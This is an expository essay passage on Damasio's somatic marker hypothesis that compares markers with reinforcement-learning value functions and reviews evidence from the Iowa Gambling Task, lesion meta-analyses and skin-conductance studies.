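The as-if route makes the hypothesis hard to test. If decisions depend on signals from the body, people who receive fewer of those signals should decide badly. But if they decide well, a defender can say that their brains simulated the body instead.

In the discussion printed with Damasio's 1996 paper, the psychologist B. J. Everitt asked whether interfering with the bodily changes would alter how people gamble. Damasio replied that the brain usually bypasses the body, so changes in the body should have relatively little effect. He added that evidence from people with spinal cord or nerve damage suggested there might be some effect, and that the question needed further study.

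Colombetti concludes that the general hypothesis is nearly impossible to disprove. Markers can involve the heart, gut, muscles, hormones or the brain's representation of any of these, which may be false. Ruling out one source therefore leaves all the others. Two teams that tested patients with reduced bodily feedback noted this limitation of their own results.

Bechara and colleagues offered a partial answer in 2005, when they replied to critics on a related point. They wrote that the theory concerns the presence or absence of an emotion-related signal, conscious or not, and that its main evidence came from patients with largely intact intellect and impaired emotion. On this reading, the fair test of the theory is damage to the brain areas that both routes share, not normal decisions in people with reduced bodily feedback. In 1996 Damasio listed these areas as the vmPFC, the somatosensory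 cortex, and the amygdala and similar areas that set off bodily responses. If a patient lost them and still handled money, work and friendships well, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

So the theory can be refuted, but the defence gives the body only a small role. If the brain usually bypasses the body, the theory claims only that the brain marks options as good or bad by simulating a bodily state. Most theories of choice include some signal that marks options as good or bad, so the simulation is the distinctive part. A patient's bad decisions are not evidence for the simulation unless the damage can be tied to it.

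The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls objected that even this part is unnecessary. According to Dunn and colleagues, he argued that the brain must already have judged a prospect bad before it can produce a bodily reaction to it, so it would be simpler to send that judgement straight to the areas that control action. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* repeats the objection and describes the hypothesis as a weakened form of the James–Lange theory, the nineteenth-century view that emotional feelings arise from changes in the body. It quotes Damasio's example of a squirrel that sees a cat, is "jolted by the body state" and runs. The squirrel's brain must have recognised the cat as dangerous before the jolt, so it is unclear what the jolt adds.

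Animals had long used a bodily system to choose between good and bad responses in matters of survival, and Damasio suspected that evolution reused it for social and intellectual problems. This is plausible and would explain why humans have such a roundabout route, but it does not suggest that a designer starting afresh would need the same one.

### Markers and value functions

Dunn and colleagues note that reinforcement learning already has methods for choosing under uncertainty, and that these use estimates of future value with no body involved. This is the comparison that Patel put to Sutskever. An agent that has a value function and can predict where each option leads can choose the option with the highest value of

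E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value function's estimate for the situation that follows, and γ again makes later rewards count for less.

Anna's loan shows how close the match is. Suppose lending gains her 2 points of gratitude now and leads to a situation worth −10, because she will probably lose the money. Refusing loses her 1 point now, for awkwardness, and leads to a situation worth 0. With γ at 0.9, lending scores 2 − 9 = −7 and refusing scores −1, so she refuses. The −10 plays the same role as the marker, since it comes from experience, is available before the outcome, and applies to a new case that resembles an old one.

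Setting V to 0 for every situation is one way to express Damasio's claim that outcomes become equalised. Lending then scores 2 and refusing scores −1, so she hands over the money. With two pairs of socks, the immediate rewards are equal as well, so the scores tie. These numbers illustrate the defender's answer to Colombetti, but that answer requires accepting that r is a preference that survives the loss of V. The formula also doesn't explain the hours spent on socks. A program can break a tie at random in an instant, so if a person spends the morning on it, the cause is how that person deals with ties.

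The agent could also do without V by working out every later step. With three options at each of five steps, there are 3⁵ = 243 paths, and the number triples with each further step. This resembles the long calculations that Damasio attributes to his patients. Sutskever thought that an agent without a value function would only be slower. Damasio also expected more mistakes, because a person who reasons from scratch may leave out what experience has taught them.

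The formula leaves out several features of a marker. V(s) is a number, and its definition doesn't require a heartbeat, real or simulated. The body could enter only through the reward r, since Damasio ties reward and punishment to pain, pleasure and the regulation of the body. In most AI systems, however, the developers decide what counts as a reward.

Damasio's theory does not require conscious feeling in every case. He wrote that some daily decisions "undoubtedly proceed without feelings", because a marker can work without the person noticing it. Citing him to show that a machine must feel in order to choose therefore overstates his claim.

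The definition of V(s) also leaves out speed. V(s) is the same whether a system takes a millisecond or a week to estimate it, but quick decisions are a large part of what markers are supposed to provide.

A marker is also broader than a value. It can sharpen attention, hold a thought in mind and help stop a habitual response, and it draws on many bodily signals at once. V(s) is a single number that does none of this unless an engineer builds a system to use it that way. Dunn and colleagues point out that Damasio never specified how the brain would reduce so many signals to "good" or "bad". They suggest that a standard statistical method for compressing data could do it, but that would add to the theory.

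Dunn and colleagues also mention the possible defence that reinforcement learning methods describe the core of the marker system. The Iowa laboratory itself has used such a method to model results from the card game without referring to somatic markers. If the defence is right, Patel's comparison is good, but it no longer supports the claim that agents need emotion. The essential part of the system would be an estimate of future value, which humans happen to produce through the body.

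The comparison fails if Linquist and Bartol are right about where in the decision process somatic markers act. The formula applies to an agent that already faces a choice and will carry out whichever option scores highest. It has no term for noticing that a choice is needed or for acting on it once made. If those are the abilities EVR lost, his value function may have been intact.

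## What the Iowa Gambling Task measures

EVR passed almost every test his doctors gave him, so they could describe his bad decisions but could not produce one in the laboratory. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to elicit such decisions. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) presented the task as a small version of real-life choice, in which people have to estimate outcomes because they cannot calculate them exactly.

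EVR and patients like him did badly at the Iowa Gambling Task, and supporters of the somatic marker hypothesis took this as evidence that a lack of emotion ruins decisions. That inference depends on what the task measures. Players might lose because they lack a bodily warning, but they might also learn slowly, forget quickly or prefer decks with infrequent losses.

### Rules and payoffs

The player sits in front of four decks that look alike and receives a $2,000 loan of play money. The player turns over one card at a time, from any deck, and tries to make as much profit as possible. Every card wins money. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card. The game stops after 100 cards, but nobody tells the player this in advance.

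Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs card by card. The first ten cards of each deck work out like this:

| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Cards with a penalty | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 9 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 10 |
| Size of each penalty | $150 to $350 | $1,250 | $50 | $250 |
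| Total won | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Total lost | $1,250 | $1,250 | $250 | $250 |
| Net result | −$250 | −$250 | +$250 | +$250 |

Players lose an average of $25 per card from decks A and B and gain an average of $25 per card from C and D. Losses are frequent in A and C but rare and large in B and D.

Researchers usually reduce a whole game to a net score:

(C + D) − (A + B)

Each letter stands for the number of cards taken from that deck, so the score runs from −100 to 100. Bull, Tippett and Addis (2015), in *Decision making in healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, estimate from the published graphs that healthy players in the 1994 study took about 68 cards from the good decks and 32 from the bad ones, for a score of 36. The formula discards a lot of information. A player with no preference who takes 25 cards from each deck scores 0, and so does a player with a strong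 preference who takes 50 from B and 50 from D.

The order of the cards matters too. The first eight cards from B win $800, while the first eight from D win only $400, so a player who has seen these cards has good reason to prefer B. The ninth card from B brings the $1,250 penalty, which leaves B $350 down after nine cards, while D is $450 up. To do well, players have to give up a preference that their early wins encouraged.

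### The 1994 experiment

Bechara's team tested EVR, six similar patients, nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain, and 44 healthy adults. Healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. EVR and the six similar patients started in the same way but kept going back to A and B. Brain damage in general was not the explanation, because the nine patients with other injuries did about as well as the healthy players, even though several had poor memories.

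EVR played three more times over the following months and never improved. Five healthy people who also repeated the game got better at it.

The researchers chose the six patients because they had both vmPFC damage and a record of bad decisions. That was reasonable for a first check on whether the game detects a known problem, but the study cannot show how often vmPFC damage leads to a low score, because patients with the damage who decided normally were not eligible.

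Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations for the low scores. The patients might be unusually attracted to rewards, unusually indifferent to punishment, or insensitive to any future consequence. To choose between them, the team reversed the schedule so that the punishment came first and the reward later. The patients then seemed to respond more to the immediate punishment than to the delayed reward. The team concluded that the patients had a "myopia" for the future, though it did not publish the details of this experiment.

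Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, object that nothing in the game is delayed, since each penalty arrives with the card that causes it. Someone who cares only about the next card should still avoid deck B, because its next card loses an average of $25. Even if "future" here means the average over many cards, a player estimates that average from past cards, so getting it wrong may be a problem of learning or memory.

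The 1994 paper suggests that the patients may imagine future outcomes but fail to hold them in working memory long enough to use them. Alternatively, the outcomes may stay in mind but carry no positive or negative mark, as the somatic marker hypothesis predicts. The team's early results favoured the second explanation, or a combination of the two.

### Sweating before a bad choice

The Iowa group next added a measure of emotion. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) recorded the skin conductance of healthy people and patients with prefrontal damage as they played the game. The researchers treated a rise in sweating in the five seconds before a choice, called an anticipatory skin conductance response, as a sign of emotional arousal. They also interrupted the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew and felt about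 it.

All the players sweated more after turning a card. Healthy players also began to sweat more before they chose from a risky deck. On average, they had no idea how the game worked until about card 50, when they formed a hunch, and most could explain it by about card 80. The Iowa group reported that the healthy players began both to sweat before risky choices and to prefer the good decks before they had the hunch. The patients never began to sweat more before risky choices. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

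The group concluded that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does". The evidence for this comes from the healthy players. The patients' results are more relevant to whether lost emotion causes bad decisions. Some patients had the conscious knowledge but lacked the bodily signal and still chose badly. This is a dissociation, a pattern in which one ability is impaired and another is spared.

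This fits Damasio's theory well. But Maia and McClelland point out that damage could disconnect a patient's knowledge from both behaviour and the systems that control sweating. The patient would then know which decks are bad, choose from them anyway and not sweat, even if sweating never helped anyone choose.

The sweating is also hard to interpret, because a good prospect can be as arousing as a bad one. Results vary more in the bad decks, A and B, than in the good decks, C and D. Over the first ten cards, the standard deviation of the net result (how widely outcomes spread around their average) is about $135 for A and $375 for B, but only $25 for C and $75 for D. Healthy players may have sweated before choosing A or B simply because they could win or lose a lot of money.

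A team led by Tomb tested this in 2002 with a version of the game in which the good decks varied more. Maia and McClelland report that players sweated more before choosing the good decks and still chose them more often. The Iowa group replied that sweating might signal something bad in the original game and something good in the new one. That is possible, but the player would then need another signal to tell the two meanings apart, and Maia and McClelland note that the group had not found one.

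### How much players know

Maia and McClelland also suspected that the open-ended questions of 1997 had missed much of what players knew. People often leave things out when a question is vague, or keep quiet about a guess they are unsure of. The two researchers had 20 students play with the original questions and another 20 with a detailed questionnaire. Students in the second group rated each deck and named the one they would pick if they had to stay with it for the rest of the game. They also estimated each deck's usual win, its number of losses in ten cards and its average loss. From these estimates, Maia and McClelland worked out what each student should expect from a card:

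expected result = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A student who understood deck B would answer $100, one and $1,250, which gives 100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −$25.

From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. Their answers were more reliable than their play. Apart from one student who seemed to be choosing at random, only one ever chose well without either numerical measure showing why. Her written comments showed that she had understood the decks in her own way. The students who answered the original questions produced the same significant results as in 1997, so the difference probably comes from the detailed questions rather than from unusually perceptive students.

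Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005, accepting that simple questions can miss what people know but denying that their theory required ignorance. They also defended the skin conductance results, arguing that the responses began at a stage when even Maia and McClelland credited players with only minimal knowledge. They added that if knowledge of the decks causes the sweating, patients who had that knowledge should have sweated too.

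Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the two studies had defined a good deck differently. They had counted whichever decks had paid best in a student's own experience, which could include B early in the game, while the Iowa group had always counted C and D. When Maia and McClelland reanalysed their data with the Iowa definition, at least 80% of the students recognised the good decks by card 50 on every measure. They added that the 1997 study had no statistically significant evidence that, before card 50, players sweated more when about to choose a bad deck. Its healthy players' early preference for the good decks was not statistically significant either.

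This leaves little support for the claim that healthy people choose well before they know why. There is better support for the Iowa group's point that, in the patients, knowing which decks are bad is not enough to produce the response. But this does not show that the response would have improved the patients' choices.

The two sides also disagreed about why students who knew the good decks sometimes chose the bad ones. Bechara and colleagues took this as further proof that knowledge alone does not guarantee good decisions. Maia and McClelland attributed it to ordinary exploration, since a player who is still unsure about a deck can learn more only by trying it again.

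Maia and McClelland tested no patients and did not measure skin conductance. They claim to have shown that the behaviour of healthy players can be explained without somatic markers, not to have disproved them. In *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task*, Stocco, Fum and Napoli (2009) think conscious knowledge is probably the main influence on how people play, but cite evidence that automatic processes also bias some choices.

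### Reordered decks

If the patients do not lack a bodily warning, something else must explain their low scores. Maia and McClelland suggested impaired reversal learning, the ability to abandon a choice once it stops paying. Deck B pays well for the first eight cards, and patients who cannot overcome that first impression will keep choosing it.

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this idea by reordering the cards in each deck so that the losses came early and the decks no longer gave players a misleading first impression. On this version, patients with vmPFC damage did as well as healthy people.

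The result fits poorly with the somatic marker hypothesis, which predicts that patients who cannot mark a deck as bad should struggle whether its first loss comes on card 1 or card 9. Lesion studies usually recruit small groups, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence. But a simpler experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues in 1994 supports the same conclusion. Patients gained a point for touching one pattern on a screen and lost a point for touching another, and then the researchers swapped the two. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed, yet they kept following the old one. Maia and McClelland report that patients who had more trouble with such reversals also coped worse in daily life.

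Bechara and colleagues replied that abandoning an old choice requires a "stop" signal that is itself emotional, so their theory predicts a reversal problem. They also observed that vmPFC patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. Finally, they pointed out that many of these patients, including EVR, do well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule also changes.

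The card sorting argument is the weakest of these. As Maia and McClelland point out, card sorting requires a person to switch between features, such as from colour to shape, and this depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also dispute that the stop signal has to involve the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning.

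The stop-signal argument also makes the theory harder to test. If any signal that ends a losing habit counts as a somatic marker, the two explanations predict the same scores, so the game can't be used to tell which is right. Reversal learning also doesn't fully explain EVR's behaviour. It could explain why he would stay with a failing plan, but not why he would spend hours comparing restaurants, since there he has no old favourite to give up.

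### Forgetting and slow learning

Another possible explanation is that the loss fades from memory, which would fit the patients' habit of leaving a bad deck and then returning to it. The Iowa group's 2005 reply cites an analysis by Julie Stout and her colleagues, who fitted a learning model to vmPFC patients' choices. They found that the patients relied on the most recent result rather than on all the results so far.

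A small calculation shows how this could produce a low score. Suppose a player has just taken the ninth card from B. They have won $100 on every card and paid one penalty of $1,250, which comes to about $139 a card. Now suppose the penalty loses a fifth of its weight in the player's mind with each card they take from another deck. After n such cards, they will judge that B is worth

100 − 139 × 0.8ⁿ

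dollars a card. Immediately after the loss this is −$39, so they avoid B. After two cards it is about $11. After five it is about $54, which is more than the $50 a card they have been winning from D, so they go back to B. A player with a perfect memory would stay away. The forgetful player may have been just as upset by the loss when it happened.

Slow learning also lowers the score. If a player takes the first k cards from bad decks and the rest from good ones, the net score is 100 − 2k. A player who switches after 30 cards scores 40, and one who switches after 60 scores −20, even though both end up choosing only from good decks.

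The Iowa Gambling Task score is the same whether the memory of an old loss faded for lack of emotion or for some other reason. Lack of emotion may be the reason in the patients, which would fit Damasio's expectation that somatic markers strengthen working memory.

### Why healthy players like deck B

In many studies, healthy people avoid only deck A. If they learn to prefer decks that pay in the long run, they should avoid A and B equally. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites an earlier review in which players chose B as often as D in 13 of 17 studies.

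Lin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Reexamining the Validity and Reliability of the Clinical Version*, had 72 students play three full games in a row. They used the version that the Iowa group sells for clinical testing, in which the bad decks get worse as the game goes on. Judging from the reported differences between decks, the average student took about 31 cards from B, 28 from D, 23 from C and 19 from A in the first game. B was the most popular deck even though it is a bad one, and the average net score was only about 2.

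One likely reason is that penalties are so rare in B. Latibeaudiere and colleagues describe a comparison in which a simple rule, staying with a deck after a win and leaving it after a loss, fitted people's choices better than a standard learning model. Suppose a player stays with a deck until drawing a penalty, then moves to another at random. If the first ten cards of each deck keep repeating, a visit to A or C lasts two cards on average and a visit to B or D lasts ten. In a long game, the player takes about 42% of their cards from B, 42% from D and 8% each from A and C, for a net score of 0.

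Each of C's penalties in the table is $50, which only cancels the win on that card. If the rule is changed so that these don't count as losses, a player who tries C will never leave it and may score close to 100. That player still doesn't know what any deck pays in the long run, so a high score doesn't prove foresight either.

Chiu and colleagues found the preference for B when they reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data. Students who had answered the original questions took an average of 27 cards from B and 14 from A. Those given the detailed questionnaire took 22 from B and 15 from A. Chiu's team concludes that the students were shortsighted, and that neither unconscious emotion nor conscious knowledge explains how they played. That conclusion is too strong, because the two groups took 59 and 64 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and the totals include the early part of the game, when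 B is ahead. But the reanalysis does show that healthy people treat the two bad decks very differently, a difference that can't be seen in the net score.

The Iowa group's 2007 test manual allows for this. In the manual, many cards from A are a strong sign of impairment, but a high number from B is "less conclusive". For students of the age that Lin's team tested, as many as 38 cards from B is within the norms. By these norms, 39 of the 72 students made farsighted choices on all four decks in their first game. Lin and colleagues also applied a standard closer to the 1994 account, which counted players as farsighted if they took fewer than 25 cards from each bad deck and more than 25 from each good one, and only eight students met it.

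Not everyone prefers deck B. Bull and colleagues tested 50 healthy young adults on a close copy of the Iowa group's computer version, including a hint in the instructions that some decks are worse than others. Only four clearly preferred B and D in the first 100 cards. Earlier studies had found that players do much better with the hint. Bull's team also told participants that their pay would depend on how well they played, but the team doubts this made much difference.

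### Healthy people who score as impaired

Even under these favourable conditions, 30% of Bull's players had a net score below 10 after 100 cards, the cut-off for impairment that the Iowa group had set from the scores of vmPFC patients. The average student in the first game of Lin's study would also have counted as impaired.

Bull's team then let everyone play another 100 cards. The average score rose from 24 to 60, and the share of players below the cut-off fell to 16%. Many of the low scorers had needed more time. Some players settled on a good deck within 40 cards, others took 160, and 28% had no stable preference even after 200.

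Those who were still doing badly at the end seem to have differed from the others in more than speed. In a second card game, they were less sensitive to the size of wins and losses, though not to how often these occurred. Such a person might well underrate the single huge penalty in deck B. A low score over a long game is therefore evidence about how a person chooses, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a weak emotional reaction to large sums or a lack of interest in them when the money is imaginary.

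Testing the same person again does not solve the problem, because people who have played before know more about the decks. In Lin's study, the average net score rose from about 2 in the first game to 17 in the second and 29 in the third. A test can still be reliable if everyone improves by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. But in Bull's study, 44 players improved, six got worse, and the scores became much more spread out. Lin and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established the reliability of the clinical version. EVR's results were more consistent, since he did badly in all four sessions.

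According to Latibeaudiere and colleagues, some researchers find that people with better working memory, attention or mental flexibility score higher on the game, and others find no connection. Studies also disagree about whether impulsive people prefer the risky decks. Low scores are not specific to vmPFC damage, since patients with injuries to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the front of the brain, also do badly in several later studies. The Iowa group accepts this and attributes those patients' scores to poor working memory.

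Stocco and colleagues tried to separate learning about the decks from choosing between them. Their 152 volunteers played a normal 100-card game, then chose 20 more cards without seeing the results, so they could learn nothing new. Some had to judge whether spoken numbers were odd or even during one part or both. This distraction made it harder to learn which decks paid in the long run, but people who had already learned this could still choose well while distracted. A person who scores badly may therefore have had trouble learning about the decks rather than choosing between them.

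Stocco's team also suggests that quick emotional reactions make people sensitive to how often a deck loses, while tracking its long-term payoff takes deliberate effort. On this view, emotion draws players towards both B and D, and they learn to tell the two apart through careful thought, whereas Damasio expected them to learn much of this through emotion.

### What a low score can show about emotion

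Concluding from a low score that a player lacks some emotional signal is a reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from an observed sign of it. The more often low scores have other causes, the less reliable this inference is.

Suppose that one in ten people who take the test has an emotional fault that always causes a low score, and that 30% of the rest score low anyway, as in Bull's first 100 cards. Out of 1,000 people, 100 will score low because of the fault and 270 for other reasons, so only 27% of the low scorers will have the fault. If everyone plays 200 cards and the share of people without the fault who score low falls to 16%, that figure rises to 41%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how common such a fault is.

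Weakened emotions are a more plausible explanation for EVR's score than for the same score from a student, because his family and doctors had noticed his weakened emotions independently of the game. But the same injury could also have caused poor reversal learning or a fading memory for losses, and either could explain his score.

A better test would use patients who know which decks are bad, remember their losses and handle simple reversals normally. Bechara and colleagues say that some vmPFC patients pass reversal tasks, and that these patients may or may not fail the card game. If patients who met all three conditions failed the game, showed no anticipatory response and also failed the reordered version, a missing emotional signal would become a much better explanation, though still not the only one. A low net score alone shows only that the player took too many cards from A and B, whether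 the player is a patient, a student or a language model.

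## Whether the findings repeat in other patients

Low scores on the Iowa Gambling Task can have several causes, but they would still be informative if people with vmPFC damage had them far more often than everyone else. The 1994 study can't show this difference, because Bechara's team chose its patients partly for their record of bad decisions.

### Patients chosen for their bad decisions

Researchers call this selecting on the outcome, and it can make an effect look much more regular than it is. In an invented example, 100 people have vmPFC damage and 30 of them make ruinous decisions. On the card game, 80% of those 30 score low, as do 30% of the other 70, which is the rate Bull's team found in healthy players. Across the whole group, 24 + 21 = 45 people score low, so the damage raises the risk of a low score from 30% to 45%. A researcher who recruits only from the 30 will find low scores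 in 80% of them, and can't work out the 45% without testing the other 70.

Selection begins before a researcher gets involved. EVR became a famous patient because his life went badly wrong after his operation. Someone who has the same operation and goes back to work has little reason to see a specialist in decision-making.

### Twenty-five studies together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which helps when each one is small. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies in which adults with brain injuries played the card game. The studies included 994 patients and 1,194 controls in 39 separate samples.

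To put all the results on one scale, the team used a measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (patients' average − controls' average) ÷ standard deviation

In one of the studies, 27 patients with vmPFC damage had an average net score of −2.0, compared with 11.4 for 32 healthy people. The standard deviation within the groups was about 18.5, so g is roughly −13.4 ÷ 18.5, or −0.72.

Across all the samples with a total score, g was −0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.82 to −0.32. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen healthy person scores higher than a randomly chosen patient about 66 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the average patient takes about seven more cards from the bad decks than the average healthy person.

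The patients did about as well as the comparison group on the first 20 cards (g = 0.01), but worse on the next 20 (g = −0.28) and worse still on the last 20 (g = −0.47). The 1994 study showed the same pattern.

The results varied widely between samples, and about 78% of the variation in total scores came from differences between the samples rather than from chance. The team's estimates imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.55. If so, patients would play as well as healthy people or better in roughly 15% of similar studies. Part of the variation comes from the type of injury. The effect (g) was −0.93 for strokes, tumours and other injuries without a blow to the head, −0.49 for head injuries that doctors had confirmed, and only −0.07 for head injuries that people reported themselves.

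Another problem is that the smaller studies reported larger deficits, probably because chance affects the average of a small group more, and a team that gets a striking difference by chance is more likely to publish it than a team that finds nothing. To correct for this, Moore and colleagues related each result to its margin of error and extended the trend to a hypothetical study so large that its error would be zero. The estimated g for such a study is only −0.20, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.20.

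That interval includes both zero and the original estimate of −0.57, so the correction does not establish that brain injury lowers the score, nor does it refute the original estimate. Small studies may also find larger deficits partly because they concentrate on patients with severe, well-defined lesions, while larger studies recruit people with mild head injuries. If so, the correction removes too much.

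The evidence comes from fewer studies and people than it first appears. Sixty papers met the team's criteria, but the team left out 35 of them. Six were left out because their patients also appeared in other studies, and four of those six were by Bechara's group, including the 1994 original. The other 29 did not provide usable data, in 15 cases because they reported scores in a different format. One of those 15 was the study in which Fellows and Farah reordered the decks. The total of 1,194 controls also counts many people more than once. When a paper had no healthy comparison group, the team borrowed one from another paper, and a single group of 18 Brazilians was used for five samples. Counting each control group once gives about 590 people.

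The meta-analysis is good evidence about whether the card game detects brain injury, but its most serious limitation for the argument about EVR is that it provides very little evidence about the vmPFC. It is mostly a study of brain injury in general. Moore and colleagues wanted to compare lesion sites but found too little data. Their tables label only two samples as vmPFC patients, with 43 people between them, and only one of these, with 27 people, had the total scores needed for the −0.57.

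### Where the damage is

The best evidence for a special role of the vmPFC comes from *Lesion mapping of cognitive control and value-based decision making* (Gläscher, Adolphs and colleagues, 2012). The researchers collected scans and test results from 344 people with brain lesions, 165 of whom had damage in the frontal lobes. They divided the brain into small cubes by computer and, for each cube, compared the scores of patients whose lesion included it with the scores of patients whose lesion did not, correcting for the large number of comparisons. They also adjusted the scores for verbal ability, spatial ability and memory, so that poor memory would not be mistaken for poor judgement.

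The team ran this analysis for the Iowa Gambling Task and for four tests of cognitive control, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Cognitive control covers skills such as switching between rules and suppressing a habitual response. The gambling task was the only test on which low scores were linked to damage in the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, and the areas linked to it hardly overlapped with those linked to the other four. This matches EVR, who did well at card sorting and badly at the gambling task, and it comes from a large group of patients whom the researchers did not select for serious problems in everyday life.

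The link is moderate, however. The more of the vmPFC a lesion covered, the lower the patient's score tended to be, with a correlation of −0.37. This means about 14% of the variation in scores (the correlation squared) is shared with the extent of vmPFC damage. Damage to several other frontal areas was also associated with low scores. Only 62 patients had taken all five tests. If staff gave the card game more readily to people who seemed to have trouble with decisions, the sample still overrepresents such patients. Bechara and Hanna Damasio co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the original group, although its method leaves less room for choosing convenient patients.

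It is also unclear which side of the brain matters. Gläscher and colleagues found the vmPFC effect on the left, whereas EVR's damage was much worse on the right. In a 2003 study by Clark and colleagues, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe did worse than those with damage to the left.

Retests provide further support. *Failure to learn from repeated mistakes* (Waters-Wood, 2012) reports that people without brain damage improved considerably when they repeated the game over six years, but vmPFC patients did badly every time. EVR had shown the same pattern over a few months. Healthy people's scores are much less stable, so a deficit that lasts six years is unlikely to be the result of one bad session. However, Bechara also co-authored this study, and a lasting problem with reversal learning could explain the deficit as easily as a lasting loss of emotion.

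Other studies suggest that the impairment is not specific to vmPFC damage. Moore and colleagues report that in 2009 MacPherson and colleagues compared vmPFC patients with patients who had other frontal injuries. Both groups did worse than healthy people and did not differ significantly from each other. Fellows and Farah got the same result with the original card order when they compared vmPFC patients with patients who had dorsolateral injuries.

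Cardoso, Branco and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of frontal and cerebellar lesions on decision making*, included patients with strokes in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. These patients also scored below healthy people. But in 2017 Besnard and colleagues reported that a group of 15 patients with prefrontal lesions did slightly better than healthy people.

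The table shows average net scores from the data that Moore and colleagues collected, including studies led by Xi in 2011 and Wang in 2021. The figures for Xi's study are sums of the averages for each set of 20 cards.

| Study | Site of damage | Patients | Patients' score | Controls' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Left frontal lobe | 22 | 7.0 | 23.6 |
| Clark | Right frontal lobe | 24 | −9.1 | 23.6 |
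| Xi | vmPFC | 16 | −8.4 | 4.6 |
| Xi | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 14 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Frontal lobe | 9 | −16.4 | 23.0 |
| Cardoso and colleagues | Cerebellum | 9 | 3.8 | 23.0 |
| Besnard | Prefrontal cortex | 15 | 36.5 | 25.5 |
| Wang | vmPFC | 27 | −2.0 | 11.4 |
| Wang | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 29 | 2.9 | 11.4 |

In both studies that separate vmPFC from dorsolateral patients, the vmPFC group scored lower. In Wang's study, only the vmPFC patients did significantly worse than healthy people, but they scored just five points below the dorsolateral patients, and scores within each group varied by about 20 points, so the result is not enough to show that the two groups differ. The gap in Xi's study is larger and fits the Iowa group's view better.

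The cerebellar result is weaker evidence against the vmPFC than it first seems. Moore and colleagues report no significant difference between the frontal and cerebellar patients' total scores, but the frontal patients scored 20 points lower, a slightly larger gap than the one between the cerebellar patients and the healthy group. With nine people in each group, the test can easily miss a real difference.

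The results from Besnard's patients are harder to dismiss. Their average of 36.5 is higher than any healthy group's in the meta-analysis and roughly equals the healthy players' score in 1994. The prefrontal cortex is much larger than the vmPFC, so some of these patients may have had little vmPFC damage. Thirteen of the 15 were men, compared with eight of the 30 healthy people, and some studies find that healthy men score higher than healthy women. Neither point explains why people with frontal lesions did so well at a game meant to detect such lesions.

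These studies support the claim that patients with vmPFC damage tend to score low. The largest study found this link, and the small studies that found no difference between lesion sites were too small to detect a modest one. But a patient can score low without vmPFC damage, or have frontal damage without scoring low.

### Sweating in healthy players

The Iowa group's other main finding was that healthy players sweat before choosing from a bad deck and vmPFC patients do not. If sweating reflects a signal that guides choices, healthy people who sweat more before these choices should play better.

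*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that tested whether anticipatory sweating goes with better scores in healthy people. Most of the studies subtracted a player's skin response before choosing from the good decks from the response before choosing from the bad decks, then compared the difference with the player's score. In 15 studies with 1,147 people, the correlation was .22, so differences in anticipatory sweating go with about 5% of the variation in scores (.22 squared).

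A bodily signal may not explain even the 5%, since knowing which decks are bad could cause both the sweating and the good choices. Simonovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which players learned to choose well after about 40 cards without developing the anticipatory sweating.

A second analysis asked whether people sweat more before bad decks than before good ones, which is closer to what the Iowa group reported. Across eight studies, the effect was only .10, which accounts for 1% of the variation. Two experiments with 12 students each produced effects of .73 and .77, while the other six ranged from −.06 to .22. One study of 445 people, with an effect of .09, received two thirds of the weight. There were also signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished, and 26 such studies would make the result non-significant.

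Jenkinson, Baker and colleagues, in *Does autonomic arousal distinguish good and bad decision-making?*, divided 41 healthy people into good and bad players. They found no robust difference in skin conductance and none in heart rate. They also note that in the Iowa group's own papers, between 20% and 37% of healthy participants played as badly as vmPFC patients even though they sweated before choosing from the bad decks. The Iowa group suggested that these people were risk-takers who overrode the signal by conscious deliberation. This is possible, but Jenkinson and colleagues found that their bad players were no more impulsive than their good ones.

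If the Iowa group's explanation is right, an emotional warning is not enough for good decisions, because a person also has to act on it. Fernie and Tunney's result suggests that people can learn the game without a measurable warning. The warning may still be useful, but if both findings hold, it is unlikely to be the one thing EVR was missing.

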